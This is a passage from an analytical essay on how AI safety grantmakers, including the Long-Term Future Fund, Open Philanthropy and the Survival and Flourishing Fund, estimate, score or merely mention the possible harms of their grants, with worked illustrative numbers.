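Conjecture planned a two-day workshop with Araya, a Japanese AI company, for about 40 people. Half would be AI researchers, mostly senior, and half alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Parikh knew of very little AI safety outreach to Asia's strong academic communities, and he hoped the workshop would bring talented people into the field. He thought well of the Western guests on the list Conjecture showed him but found the Japanese ones harder to judge, because he did not know the AI scene in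 Japan.

Parikh worried that the workshop might give Conjecture more influence, a downside risk that would grow if the workshop succeeded. He doubted the integrity and judgement of Conjecture's chief executive, and he linked to two sections of a published critique of the company but declined to endorse the rest. He did not say what he feared Conjecture would do with more influence.

Parikh also worried about fungibility, a grantee's freedom to move its own money elsewhere once a grant pays for one of its projects. An organisation with money to spare has a reason to show funders its most attractive project, even if it would have paid for that project itself. Parikh could not tell whether Conjecture would have held the workshop without the grant. If it would have, the grant would in effect fund whatever Conjecture did with the money it saved, and he was less excited about some of its other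 activities.

Given all this, he rated the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, though he did not consider this discount particularly reliable. He still thought the case for the grant was pretty solid, so he presumably believed that, before the discount, the workshop was at least four times as good as a grant that only just met the fund's standard. He did not mention reducing the amount or attaching conditions.

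Parikh did not say how much of the discount was for harm and how much for fungibility, so a reader can only work out what different splits would imply. In the following example, every figure is invented except the discount to a quarter. Suppose the workshop would have been worth 100 units of good without his concerns, and so 25 with them. Suppose also there was an even chance that Conjecture would have held it anyway, in which case the grant would have freed up money that Conjecture then spent on something worthless. Fungibility alone cuts the value from 100 to 50. The worry about influence has to account for the remaining drop to 25, so the expected harm is 25 units, or half of what fungibility left.

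| Value left after fungibility (illustrative) | Expected harm needed to reach 25 | Harm that would cancel all the value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 | about 1.4 times as much |
| 50 | 25 | twice as much |
| 30 | 5 | six times as much |
| 25 | none | not applicable |

The last column matters because Parikh distrusted his own figure. If he underestimated fungibility, the grant achieved less than he thought, but its value could not fall below zero as long as Conjecture's other activities were harmless. If he underestimated the harm, the grant could have left the world worse off. This would take an error of 40% in the first row and a factor of six in the third.

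The two concerns can also overlap. Suppose there is the same even chance that Conjecture would have paid for the workshop itself, and that it would spend the savings on something that did 50 units of damage. The average of 100 and minus 50 is 25, which gives Parikh's quarter without a separate allowance for influence. But he wrote only that he was less excited about the other activities, not that they were harmful.

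### Multiplying and subtracting

A discount factor lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the estimate of a grant's value but never turn it negative. That works for fungibility and doubts about success, which make a grant less useful without making it dangerous, but it works poorly for harm, which can exceed the grant's benefits.

To allow for that, the manager has to subtract. Let *p* be the chance that a grant does some good and *B* the size of the good, and let *q* be the chance that it does harm and *H* the size of the harm. Then

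expected value = (*p* × *B*) − (*q* × *H*).

The grant breaks even when the two products are equal, at *q* = (*p* × *B*) / *H*. If the chance of harm is higher than that, the grant does more harm than good on average, even ignoring its cost.

A safety project might also speed up AI, and both effects can be measured in days of preparation for powerful AI. In this example, again with invented numbers, the project has a 10% chance of showing people how to control such systems ten days sooner, which is worth one day on average. If companies find the results useful, powerful AI arrives four days sooner, so the grant breaks even when the chance of that is 25% (1/4). At 10% the grant gains 0.6 of a day on average (1 − 0.4), and at 40% it loses 0.6 of a day (1 − 1.6).

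The same calculation can be written as a multiplier, 1 − (*q* × *H*) / (*p* × *B*). In the example, the multiplier is 0.6 when the chance of harm is 10%, zero at 25%, and −0.6 at 40%. So a manager can express harm as a discount, provided the multiplier can go below zero. If Parikh's discount had been entirely for harm, his multiplier of a quarter would mean he expected the harm to be three quarters as large as the good.

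Multiplying a grant's value by a discount factor, instead of subtracting the expected harm, can lead a fund to approve a harmful grant if the grant is cheap. Suppose that a $5,000 project would do $200,000 worth of good, and a worried manager multiplies this by 0.1. The result is $20,000, four times the cost, so the grant looks excellent. If the expected harm is $250,000, the project does $50,000 more harm than good on average and would be a mistake even if it were free. With expensive grants, a fund with a high standard would reject the project under either method, because a very small discount factor puts its value below the standard.

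Giving less money doesn't necessarily help. If the good and the harm both depend on how many people use the research, as they did with the Long-Term Future Fund's steering grant, then halving the grant may halve both. The net effect would then be half as large, but it would still be good or bad as before. In such a case the fund manager should either pay in full or refuse, unless some condition on the grant would reduce the harm more than the good.

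The quantities in the formula are very hard to estimate. Nobody can measure how many days earlier powerful AI will arrive because of a paper, and a manager who guessed would be multiplying one speculative number by another. Cotra's survey about Open Philanthropy's benchmark programme avoided this by asking people whether the programme was good on the whole, without asking them to estimate the four quantities. For many grants, that is probably the most that people can estimate honestly, though Parikh attempted more.

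### How often grantmakers calculate

Soon after the payout report came out, a donor asked the Long-Term Future Fund's managers how many of their evaluations included a back-of-the-envelope calculation, a rough explicit estimate of a grant's costs and effects. One manager guessed 5 to 20%, but said they did not have a great sense of the true figure. Applied to the period's 327 grants, that guess would mean between 16 and 65 calculations. The managers wrote longer entries for only 15 grants, so on that estimate the public could not have seen every calculation, even if each entry had included one.

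The managers had reasons for calculating so rarely. One often handled similar grants and saw little point in repeating the same estimate for each. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grant, such as independent researchers, websites and community-building projects, and then judged individual applications by rules of thumb. That saves time, but it works better for benefits than for harms. The typical independent researcher does little damage, so the estimate for the class includes almost no harm, and a manager who doesn't notice that a particular researcher's project is dangerous will apply the same low figure to it.

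A third approach was to compare an application with an imaginary marginal grant, one that only just deserved funding. If an application asks for $100,000 and the marginal grant costs $25,000, the manager considers whether four marginal grants would do more good. This deals with harm quite well in principle, since any number of slightly useful grants is better than one harmful grant. But it gives the manager only a preference, with no number to publish.

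The Long-Term Future Fund's team also created the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) for donors interested specifically in AI. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, the manager responsible for an application writes an assessment and gives a score from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment and add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. The fund warns that bad grants can be "actively harmful", and it tries to screen out those with a high enough chance of doing great damage. It is particularly concerned about faster AI progress and "safety-washing", in which a company uses safety work to make dangerous AI look acceptable.

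A scale with negative numbers lets a manager who expects damage lower an application's average further than one who expects no effect. Suppose that three managers score an application at +4 and a fourth, who expects it to achieve nothing, gives it 0. The average is 3, which would pass a threshold of 2.5. If the fourth manager expects damage and gives it −5, the average is 1.75 and the application fails. But −5 is the lowest possible score, even for a manager who thinks the damage would be a hundred times larger than the good. With nine supporters at +4, one −5 leaves the average at 3.1, still above the threshold. The ARM Fund doesn't define negative scores, and a manager might also give one to a project that is merely a bad use of money.

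### Open Philanthropy's ranking of its grants

In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, areas it called "longtermist" because they bear on the long-run future. FTX's collapse had shrunk other funding for this work, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's own resources. To set a new standard and decide which grants were worth repeating, its staff ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, together with some grants from funders linked to FTX.

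The funder ranked grants by asking, of any two, which it would make if it could make only one. It relied on rough estimates of impact and on grantmakers' intuitions. It sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because the first million dollars might do far more good than the next. It then divided the list into tiers and considered how much it could spend each year if the available capital had to last 20 to 50 years. It decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and grants in the fifth under some conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

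About 40% of the money from those 18 months went to grants in the top four tiers, and about 70% to grants in the top five. Karnofsky thought 55% was a reasonable estimate of the share that would have met the new standard, and he insisted that this did not make the other 45% bad grants.

Expected harm could have lowered a project's place in this ranking, but the ranking doesn't show which grants, if any, were expected to do harm. The lowest grant on the list might be harmful, useless or only slightly less good than the one above it. Open Philanthropy didn't publish the list, although the leaders of several organisations it had funded, including Lightcone Infrastructure and Rethink Priorities, offered to have their tiers made public. Karnofsky's explanation of the method covers budgets, diminishing returns and the growth of the field, but not harm.

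Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, the staff should estimate how much each grant does per dollar for the long-run future, perhaps by how far it reduces the probability of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover. A grant that raised that probability would have had a negative estimate. But he had tried this sort of calculation and seen other attempts, and none had produced recommendations he trusted enough to set aside his less formal judgement. He thought a version good enough to guide decisions would take much more time than anyone had spent on it, and the staff had grants to investigate. His reluctance is understandable, but without such estimates the ranking could show only which grants were better than others.

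### How the S-Process turns estimates into money

Recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds enter numbers for the organisations they consider, so of all the funders here this one should have the most quantified harms. Whether it has any depends on what the software does with the numbers. The following steps fill out the earlier description of the S-Process:

1. The recommenders look through the applications and declare conflicts of interest. The others vote on who must stay out of which decisions.
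2. For each application they evaluate, recommenders draw a curve for how much good each further dollar would do. In 2021 they set the value of the first dollar, the point at which further dollars became worthless, and the bend of the curve between the two. The software does not let a curve rise.
3. The recommenders read one another's notes, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
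4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how much money to entrust to each.
5. The software hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. The recommenders take turns, and each step goes to the organisation where that recommender's curve puts the highest value on a further dollar. The organisation moves down its curve, and the software repeats the process.
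6. The funder looks at the result, can adjust it, and decides how much to give.

In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka, who helped build the system, emphasised the last step to Chen. He said that a donor can see where another million dollars would go before committing it, and can withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning looks poor. He described each recommender's curves as a list of organisations in the order they should get money.

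An invented example shows how the software treats a worry about harm. A recommender named Ann directs $70,000 and likes two organisations, X and Y. She values the first dollar to X at 10, falling steadily to zero at $100,000, and the first dollar to Y at 6, falling steadily to zero at $60,000. The software gives the first $40,000 to X, at which point the next dollar is worth 6 at either organisation. It then splits the remaining $30,000 equally, so X receives $55,000 and Y receives $15,000.

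Suppose a second recommender, Ben, believes X will do serious damage. He sets his curve for X to zero, so his own money goes elsewhere, but Ann's $55,000 still goes to X. Even if he could enter minus 100, her turns would not change, because the software compares Ann's values only with each other. To stop the grant, Ben has to persuade Ann or the funder.

A negative number could make a difference in one place, the Synthetic Mean Recommender in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent rounds, which distributes money according to the equally weighted average of all the recommenders' curves. Suppose three of twelve recommenders value the first dollar to an organisation at 8 and the other nine value it at zero. The average is 2. If one of the nine could enter −30 for an expected harm, the average would fall to −0.5 and the synthetic recommender would give nothing.

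It is unclear from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements whether recommenders can enter negative values. The fund's account of its second 2023 round explains that each recommender specifies "a marginal value function" for every application, but gives no lower limit for the function (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The 2024 and 2025 announcements, which use the term "marginal utility functions", don't give one either. The best evidence comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was a recommender in 2021. He suggested afterwards that the fund should allow and encourage people to enter negative numbers, to represent harm, and make them highly visible to the other recommenders. This suggests that the software didn't already work that way, and the curve he described ended at zero. The fund may have changed the software since then.

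The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses asterisks to mark grants it disowns. Its 2023 list has none, but its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) puts two asterisks beside the Charter Cities Institute, for which it recommends $119,000. All of that money came from the Freedom Track, where one recommender's enthusiasm could have been enough to secure funding.

### What a low figure can mean

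The 2025 table lists $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from the Main Track and $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track. Although the institute is controversial, the small Main Track figure does not show that the recommenders feared it would do harm, because several more ordinary explanations also fit.

Two of the six Main Track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, work for the institute. Under the rules that Mowshowitz described in 2021, recommenders can't give money to an organisation if they have a conflict of interest, so if the Survival and Flourishing Fund still applied those rules, neither could have supported the institute. Recusal isn't the whole explanation, because the Main Track gave the institute nothing in the 2024 round, for which the fund named neither Bourgon nor Soares as a recommender.

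The remaining Main Track recommenders may also have seen that the Freedom Track was paying. A curve describes the value of a further dollar, which falls as an organisation receives more money from any source, so a recommender who admired the institute could still give it very little. The synthetic recommender's zero could have the same cause. Habryka told Chen that funders have to watch for recommenders who deliberately rank a favourite organisation low because they expect someone else to pay for it.

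Other recommenders may have had no opinion. In 2026, a recommender in that year's round published a long criticism, *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund's staff replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that the required workload had otherwise been the same in 2025, when there were about 120. The three members of the Fairness Track gave the institute nothing in 2025, but it is quite possible that all three spent their time on other applications.

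The $1,607,000 total also reflects more than enthusiasm for the institute. All but $215,000 of it is a matching pledge, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if the institute raises money from other donors. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted such pledges because it counted the outside money they would have to attract. The institute's total the year before was $54,000, all from the Freedom Track. Two of that track's three recommenders, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, took part in both years. It seems unlikely that their view of the institute's merits or dangers changed enough in a year to explain a roughly thirtyfold increase. The pledges were new in 2025, the track had over four times as much money to distribute, and its third recommender may have changed.

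The funder's preferences can have as much influence as the recommenders'. In 2023, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, gave through the same round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $1,000 from Tallinn for the Oxford China Policy Lab. Both donors had access to the same recommenders' estimates, but they may have trusted different recommenders, or Tallinn may have given less because the Future of Life Institute was covering the costs. A reader could not tell from the $1,000 alone whether anyone considered the group harmful.

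Some figures may even be accidental. The recommender behind *SFF is very suboptimal* noticed that an experienced colleague's curves put no value on funding beyond $1.7 million for any applicant. After they discussed it, the colleague raised the curves for some applicants, so the zeros for those applicants were clearly not firm judgements that more money would do harm. Another participant, who thought he might be the colleague, wrote that the choice had made more sense in context, but he endorsed the criticism.

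Sometimes the recommenders' final estimates also came too late to change what an organisation received. The quick speculation grants of 2025 exceeded the eventual recommendations by $590,000 in total. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $85,000 for the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had already been awarded $235,000. If the recommenders lowered that estimate because they feared some harm, this did not reduce the institute's grant.

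### What Mowshowitz saw behind the numbers

Mowshowitz was one of six recommenders in a late 2021 round, and his account is the fullest public description of how recommenders dealt with harm. He says they discussed it a good deal, but very little of that discussion appears in the results.

Several organisations that some recommenders had at first intended to fund seemed harmful to others in the group, and many of these got nothing as a result. The objectors could not block the funding, but the group was cooperative and its members took each other's opinions into account. The fund's announcements list only the organisations it recommends, so they don't show these decisions. Mowshowitz did not name the organisations, and the fund requires recommenders who publish their inputs to respect applicants' privacy.

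The recommenders also debated whether to count scientific progress as a harm, since it might bring powerful AI closer. They agreed that work specifically advancing powerful AI was quite bad. They considered other science, technology and economic growth good, but less so because of this concern. They applied this discount across a large round of grants, and the public has never seen its size. Perhaps it had no definite size, and each recommender adjusted the curves by intuition.

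Mowshowitz described a common line of thought that a cheap project might not achieve much but was very unlikely to do damage, so it was worth funding. This reasoning was easy because more money was available than the recommenders could find good uses for. They were much more reluctant to fund projects with an obvious possible harm, and he thought this was partly risk aversion. He would have accepted some danger from a project that was clearly important.

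The numbers were a poor record of all this, even for the people who entered them. Mowshowitz believed that honest estimates of different organisations' impact should differ by factors of ten or a hundred, yet nobody entered figures so far apart. Everyone more or less ranked the organisations and chose values to match. He complained that the process hardly distinguished a recommender who found a project unimpressive from one who thought it terrible.

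Mowshowitz saw two cruder ways of opposing a grant. The first was a veto. At the start of the round, a single objection would have kept a grant off the public list, though the organisation would still have received the money. Mowshowitz would have felt obliged to use the veto against one organisation, and against two others if they had come closer to being funded, because silence would have looked like approval. The other recommenders felt the same awkwardness, and the group voted unanimously to give up the veto so that the list would be complete. The asterisks introduced later let a recommender object in public without hiding the grant. The second way was an ultimatum, which he thought somebody would have used if one particular organisation had been about to receive money.

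The system could also be gamed. If Ben, from the earlier example, wants to keep Ann's money away from X, he can stop funding an organisation they both like. Ann then has to pay for it herself and has less left for X. In the figures, Ben would appear to have lost interest in the organisation. Mowshowitz wrote that there were many such options, and that they were especially tempting when someone else was considering a project he thought harmful. He said he had resisted them and strongly felt that the others had too.

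Mowshowitz is a severe critic of effective altruism, and he admitted that he had failed to get many of his concerns across to the other five recommenders. Some of the harms that worried him were unusual, such as the damage done by rewarding organisations for worthless work that looks right. His colleagues might well have described the meetings differently. But most of what matters here concerns what the group did, including the vetoes, the agreed discount and the projects that lost support. Two of those colleagues, Habryka and Beth Barnes, had also made their names public and could have corrected him.

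By 2026 the fund's organisers were also restricting grants by rules unrelated to the curves. Habryka told Chen that they had permanently banned applicants whose work looked remotely like advocating violence, even in a fictional character's jokes, and had suddenly stopped speculation grants to advocacy organisations. He thought this had delayed $3 million to $10 million for about 25 groups. Habryka was preparing a rival platform at the time, so he had an interest in the fund's shortcomings, and he didn't give the organisers' reasons. *SFF is very suboptimal*, whose author also preferred Habryka's plans, described confusing new policies meant to keep advocacy projects from receiving a large share of the money.

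## Harms mentioned only as caveats

Recommenders in the S-Process have to turn their worries into numbers, however crude. Managers who write prose can mention that harm is possible, or unlikely, and move on. Some mention harm only to dismiss it, while others admit that a whole fund may be doing damage. Rationales also contain reservations that look like warnings of harm but are about the quality of the work.

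### Reassurance in the 2019 report

In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, Oliver Habryka reassured readers about three grants, together worth $58,000, or about 6% of the round.

The largest of these grants paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel whose characters reason like scientists. Mikhail Yagudin's group planned to give them to the medallists, about 650 in all, of two mathematics competitions for school students, in Kyiv and St Petersburg. Habryka believed the book had brought a substantial number of the best people into the field, and that olympiad winners were talented and still free to choose what to do with their lives. He was less sure of the team, because he didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him. But two groups with experience of such projects were involved, and he felt comfortable recommending the grant, "especially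 given its relatively limited downside".

Habryka didn't explain why the downside was limited. The nearest thing to an argument comes earlier in the entry, where he wrote that adults who try to change the course of young people's lives should respect their autonomy and not put them under social pressure they haven't learned to handle. He expected the competitions' organisers, who would hand out the books, to have plenty of experience in protecting minors. This is a decent answer to one possible harm, but it doesn't cover the leaflet on effective altruism and rationality that Yagudin's group offered to include. A parent might regard the leaflet as recruitment, which could bring the movement bad publicity. Also, if these students are young enough for a book to change their lives for the better, as the case for the grant assumes, another influence could change them for the worse. Still, Habryka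 was probably right that the downside was limited, because students could simply stop reading the book.

Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study current AI techniques and AI safety before starting a doctorate. Habryka felt less confident about this grant than about any other he recommended in the round. He had heard generally positive reviews of Lummis but hadn't looked into them in detail, and he had seen no clear evidence about Lummis's judgement. He wrote that he would have talked to Lummis if he had had even a little more time. He was comfortable with less checking because this was the smallest grant of the round and seemed unlikely to have any large negative consequences.

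The fund can lose only $10,000, which is a good reason to spend less time checking whether the grant will succeed. The claim about consequences is a weaker reason, because a manager who skips the checks is less likely to discover the harm. Habryka could reasonably answer that he knew what he was funding, and that somebody working through textbooks at home can't do much damage. But he also hoped Lummis would organise events and help build the alignment community in Montreal. He feared that the AI Safety Camp near Madrid might do lasting harm in Europe, but he didn't ask whether a weak community could do the same in Montreal.

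In the entry on Lummis, Habryka also worried that people on a conventional academic path could easily end up working on AI capabilities, which he thought generally does harm even when the researcher cares about safety. He thought the grant would help prevent this by giving Lummis time to think about safety first, and it probably would. But it also paid for practice in deep reinforcement learning, and Habryka didn't mention that this is useful to capabilities researchers too.

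Habryka's third reassurance was about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman for independent research with John Salvatier, who studies how experts can pass on their skills to people in other fields. Habryka hesitated more than usual over this grant. He was its main supporter on the committee, he and Flexman lived in the same group house, and he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's judgement that an outsider could verify. He still thought the grant "very unlikely to have any significant negative consequences". His reasons for hesitating are all reasons to trust his opinion of Flexman less, including this reassurance. He deserves credit for disclosing them, but he gave no separate argument about harm. Salvatier had asked for money to hire Flexman, but Habryka chose to pay Flexman directly so that he could switch projects if the collaboration didn't suit him, a precaution against failure rather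 than harm.

Grant size doesn't explain why Habryka was relaxed about these grants. The Madrid camp, which worried him far more, cost less than the novels, but it brought many people together and might shape a whole region's research. Two of the three reassurances are about individuals who would mostly study or do research, and the nature of that work supports the reassurance better than the grant size does, though Habryka didn't spell this out.

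### A harm implied by its denial

Habryka's entry on Robert Miles, who makes videos on AI alignment, is harder to classify. Among his reasons for optimism, Habryka wrote, "I don't expect Rob to take unilateral action in this domain." He didn't say what unilateral action would be, but in this field the phrase usually refers to the unilateralist's curse, the problem Ajeya Cotra's survey was meant to avoid. A video-maker could act unilaterally by publicising an idea that researchers thought dangerous to spread, or by starting a public campaign they thought premature. Habryka must have had some such harm in mind when he wrote this.

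Unlike the remarks on Flexman, this denial follows some evidence. Miles often asked researchers which ideas needed better explanations, and a person who regularly asks others what to say is less likely to surprise them. This makes Habryka's view understandable, but it isn't conclusive, because Miles could consult people about his explanations and still act alone on something else.

The harm also affected the decision, because Miles's caution counted in his favour. Habryka might have hesitated over an equally skilled presenter who never consulted anyone. The entry includes no estimate of the harm's size, no description of what might happen and no change to the grant because of it, so the harm is still a caveat, though a more useful one than the assurances about Lummis and Flexman. The caveat also suggests a filter that readers normally can't see. If Habryka looked for this caution in everyone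 who applied to communicate with the public, those who lacked it would have received no grant and no entry.

### Reservations about merit

Habryka's only explicit reservation about Miles was unrelated to harm. In the previous round, Miles had asked for money to make videos for a group called RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of the group's product and thought Miles would do better to make his own videos, but he left Miles free to work with the group.

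Doubts about whether a project will succeed can have large effects on a grant. Anthony Aguirre asked for $150,000 to expand Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Habryka worried that nobody worked on the project full time and that it was competing with a better-resourced rival, the Good Judgment Project. The managers recommended $70,000, and Habryka could imagine recommending the rest if a capable person took charge. He feared only that Metaculus would struggle, so the smaller grant is not an example of a warning of harm changing a decision.

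On Manifund, Ryan Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that helps experienced academics from fields outside computer science to develop new approaches to AI safety. He wrote three paragraphs under the form's heading for main reservations:

- PIBBSS seemed to be moving away from speculative basic research towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake, because the field needs a reputable home for "weird ideas".
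- He hadn't examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants and wasn't entirely confident in its method. He urged the organisation to publish its selection process and ask for criticism.
- His money might make little difference, because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a good track record.

If all three of Kidd's reservations were right, PIBBSS would achieve less than it could, or would have achieved the same without his grant, but nobody outside the organisation would be worse off. He gave the minimum the project had asked for, partly because of the last reservation and partly to give other donors time to consider the project.

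Kidd's first reservation was that the shift in direction would leave speculative ideas without a home. He did not argue that it would worsen the trade-off between safety and capabilities, although his own profile lists a good trade-off as one of his criteria and other applicants had warned that work on interpretability could speed up AI. He also praised PIBBSS for pursuing impact in a "higher-variance" way than MATS, the training programme he runs. Strictly, higher variance means more very bad results as well as more very good ones, but Kidd evidently pictured research that usually comes to nothing and occasionally matters a great deal, with no result worse than failure.

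Open Philanthropy had similar reservations about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose mathematical approach to alignment differs from most other safety research. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains a grant of $3.75 million over three years and discusses a $500,000 grant from 2016, which Open Philanthropy had made "despite strong reservations". In 2016 its staff were not convinced that the institute's approach was valuable compared with other directions, and they had trouble judging the technical quality of its results. They also thought a large grant might suggest a stronger endorsement than they intended, particularly because they had made few other grants in the area.

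Of these worries, only the one about endorsement could involve anyone else. A large grant from a prominent funder may persuade other donors and young researchers that an approach is sound. Habryka described that sort of damage in his entry on Alex Turner. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote only that the signal would be too strong, not that anyone would act on it and be worse off. The worry helped keep the 2016 grant small, which probably cost the institute money. But it reads most naturally as a concern about being misunderstood, so it falls short of a downside risk.

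By October 2017, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had given a very positive review of the institute's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more grants in the field, so a large one would no longer stand out. The new grant was seven and a half times the size of the old one and was meant to cover about half the institute's budget.

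The review made a great success seem more likely, which is what matters if the worst outcome is wasted money. It would have done little to address a fear that the institute's ideas might mislead the field, but the page mentions no such fear, so the reasoning is consistent. A reader who remembers only the phrase "strong reservations" could easily think that Open Philanthropy had once considered the institute dangerous.

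### Doubts about a whole fund

The most serious published caveats are about the Long-Term Future Fund as a whole. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their report covering the period to March 2024 that they could not give donors strong assurances. They were summarising a LessWrong discussion from the previous year, in which several managers had gone into much more detail.

The discussion began with an appeal for donations by Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, which Zhang posted as Linch (2023) at the end of August 2023. The fund wanted to raise about $2.7 million over six months. The appeal lists downside risks that the two managers considered structural and did not expect to resolve. They had less control over their grantees than the director of a medium-sized organisation has over staff, so they were less able to stop a grantee from sharing dangerous information or damaging the reputation of effective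 altruism. They also wrote that giving to the fund centralises donors' money, and that small grants may encourage talented people to live from grant to grant when they could do more good in ordinary jobs. The appeal doesn't mention faster AI progress as a risk of the fund's grants.

A reader commented that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if not for the theory that AI safety is really a front for advancing AI capabilities. They did not expect to be persuaded otherwise, but thought other donors might appreciate reassurance that giving to the fund was not actively harmful.

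Replying in a personal capacity, Zhang wrote that nobody could promise that donating was definitely good on balance, "because such a claim wouldn't be true", and doubted that any action meant to improve the long-run future could have more than about a 60% or 70% chance of turning out well. Zhang thought the most obvious way for the fund to do harm was to advance capabilities more than safety. Zhang guessed that the managers were more careful about this than most large funders in the field, but thought that a donor with good judgement who cared only about avoiding this harm could do better alone. Zhang couldn't list the fund's ten most harmful grants because the fund had not kept good track of them, though the managers were working on it.

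Zhang flagged risks in colleagues' grants and found that they responded sensibly. These risks were more often about people hurting one another or about professional integrity than about capabilities, which perhaps never came up. Zhang also liked a few grants that the fund could not make for legal or publicity reasons. For the most promising of these, a manager tried to put the applicant in touch with another funder, so a project that one funder considered too risky might still go ahead with money from someone else.

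#### Many slightly favourable bets

Another reader asked how Zhang had reached such a low upper limit. Zhang explained that a project does good only if a long chain of assumptions holds, so a funder has to think of its grants as many coin flips, each slightly more likely to turn out well than badly.

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. On average, the total is 20 units of good (60 − 40). If the grants are independent, the chance that the total is positive is about 97%, compared with 60% for any single grant.

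Zhang gave reasons to expect worse results than this. Grants differ enormously in their effects, and one exceptionally bad grant could cancel the good of all the others. In the example, one grant that did 30 units of harm would wipe out the average gain. Grants also share assumptions, so if all 100 rest on the same mistaken idea about AI, they fail together, and in the extreme case the chance of a good total falls back to 60%. And a funder may not get to make many grants that matter before powerful AI arrives. Zhang's intuition was that the fund's grants were highly but not perfectly correlated, and that a few might well outweigh the rest.

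This number is of little use for judging a grant because it applies to nearly everything people do for the sake of the long-run future, and it gives the chance of harm but not its size. Zhang also warned readers not to rely on it, since anything from slightly over 50% to 90% seemed defensible. Parikh's discount for the Conjecture workshop was no more reliable, but it applied to a specific grant.

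#### What the other managers wrote

Lawrence Chan had evaluated more of the fund's recent AI safety applications than any other manager, and worked at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. He sympathised with the worry but thought the fund's effect on capabilities was small. He argued that nearly all the people concerned about safety who had advanced capabilities had been trying to do so. GPT-3, for example, was not a by-product of alignment research. He guessed that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as much as research that helps by accident, which would make the side effects of safety work small compared with its benefits. He also thought that a lack of money from the fund was pushing researchers towards Anthropic, because there were few other safety jobs.

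Chan made one exception, for some of the people who first applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. He thought the people who had made language models commercially viable had not done a good thing, though he was unsure how much the safety community had contributed. If the effects of grants vary as widely as Zhang believed, a single case like this could outweigh many harmless projects, so an average ratio of ten to one is not very reassuring.

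A fellow manager accepted Chan's point about jobs only while the fund was short of money. With more money, the manager would also want to support promising people who were still learning, and expected more of them to advance capabilities. More donations could therefore make the fund's average grant riskier.

Habryka was the least reassuring. He wrote that he was also very worried and found the reader's theory fairly plausible. The only reassurance he offered was that he thought about the problem a lot and tried to counteract it in his own evaluations, which were by then a small minority of the total. He thought it unlikely that AI safety was simply a front, and more plausible that AI companies and people in the effective altruism network had captured the subject and were using it mainly to build their own influence. He also thought the large sums people were making from AI had distorted their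 view of the risks.

One participant listed ways an alignment grant could backfire, such as a promising idea wasting other researchers' time, a modest safety improvement encouraging companies to push ahead faster, or a safety measure preventing a small accident that would have frightened governments into action. The same person still thought that funding promising alignment research was better than not funding it. Another participant distinguished between being confident that a project is a good bet and being confident that it will turn out well, and suspected that most people in the field had only the first kind of confidence.

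Managers who wrote little about capabilities in most of their payout report entries discussed the danger in detail in a comment thread after the donor asked about harm. Zhang suspected that those who joined in were gloomier than the typical manager. If so, the summary in the payout report makes the fund's managers sound more worried than they were, though it leaves out nearly all the reasons. Jaan Tallinn, discussing his investment in Anthropic online, said that doubt over whether an action helps or harms also comes up repeatedly in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's debates.

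### Empty or honest

One can object that a caveat takes no effort to write and gives the reader no information. The assurance that Flexman's grant was very unlikely to do significant harm would fit hundreds of the fund's grants to individuals equally well, as would the admission that any of its grants might do more harm than good. A writer can also include a caveat in order to have something to point to if a grant goes wrong.

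In defence of these caveats, a vague statement may be the most accurate one available, because nobody knows how likely a course of private study is to cause harm or how large the harm would be. A made-up figure would make the assessment look more careful than it was. Dropping the caveat would be worse, since readers might then assume that the manager saw no risk. Zhang's entry on the anonymous biosecurity grant illustrates another reason for vagueness. The grantee was looking for weaknesses in the security of new biotechnology, and Zhang judged that "the downside risks of doing this work well were nontrivial". A detailed description of a weakness could presumably help an attacker, and a detailed description of the risk might too.

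Even there, Zhang explained how the fund had handled the problem. Zhang had asked an academic in the field for frank feedback and checked the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher outside academia, and both were in favour. Zhang also admitted to relying on advisers more than was comfortable. This lets a donor judge whether the fund took reasonable steps, though not the risk itself. Habryka's remarks about the olympiad organisers and about Miles's habit of consulting researchers serve the same purpose, but he gives no such information with his reassurance about Flexman.

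A writer who doesn't know how large a harm would be should still describe it. Zhang had no idea how much a paper on steering language models would speed up AI, but explained in a few sentences how it might. Habryka could have done the same for the novels by adding a line about parents or publicity. The managers' doubts about their fund as a whole are different, because they apply to every grant and would be tedious to repeat in every entry. Publishing them once helps donors decide whether to give to the fund, but doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular grant was a mistake.

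## Harms that do not appear, and why

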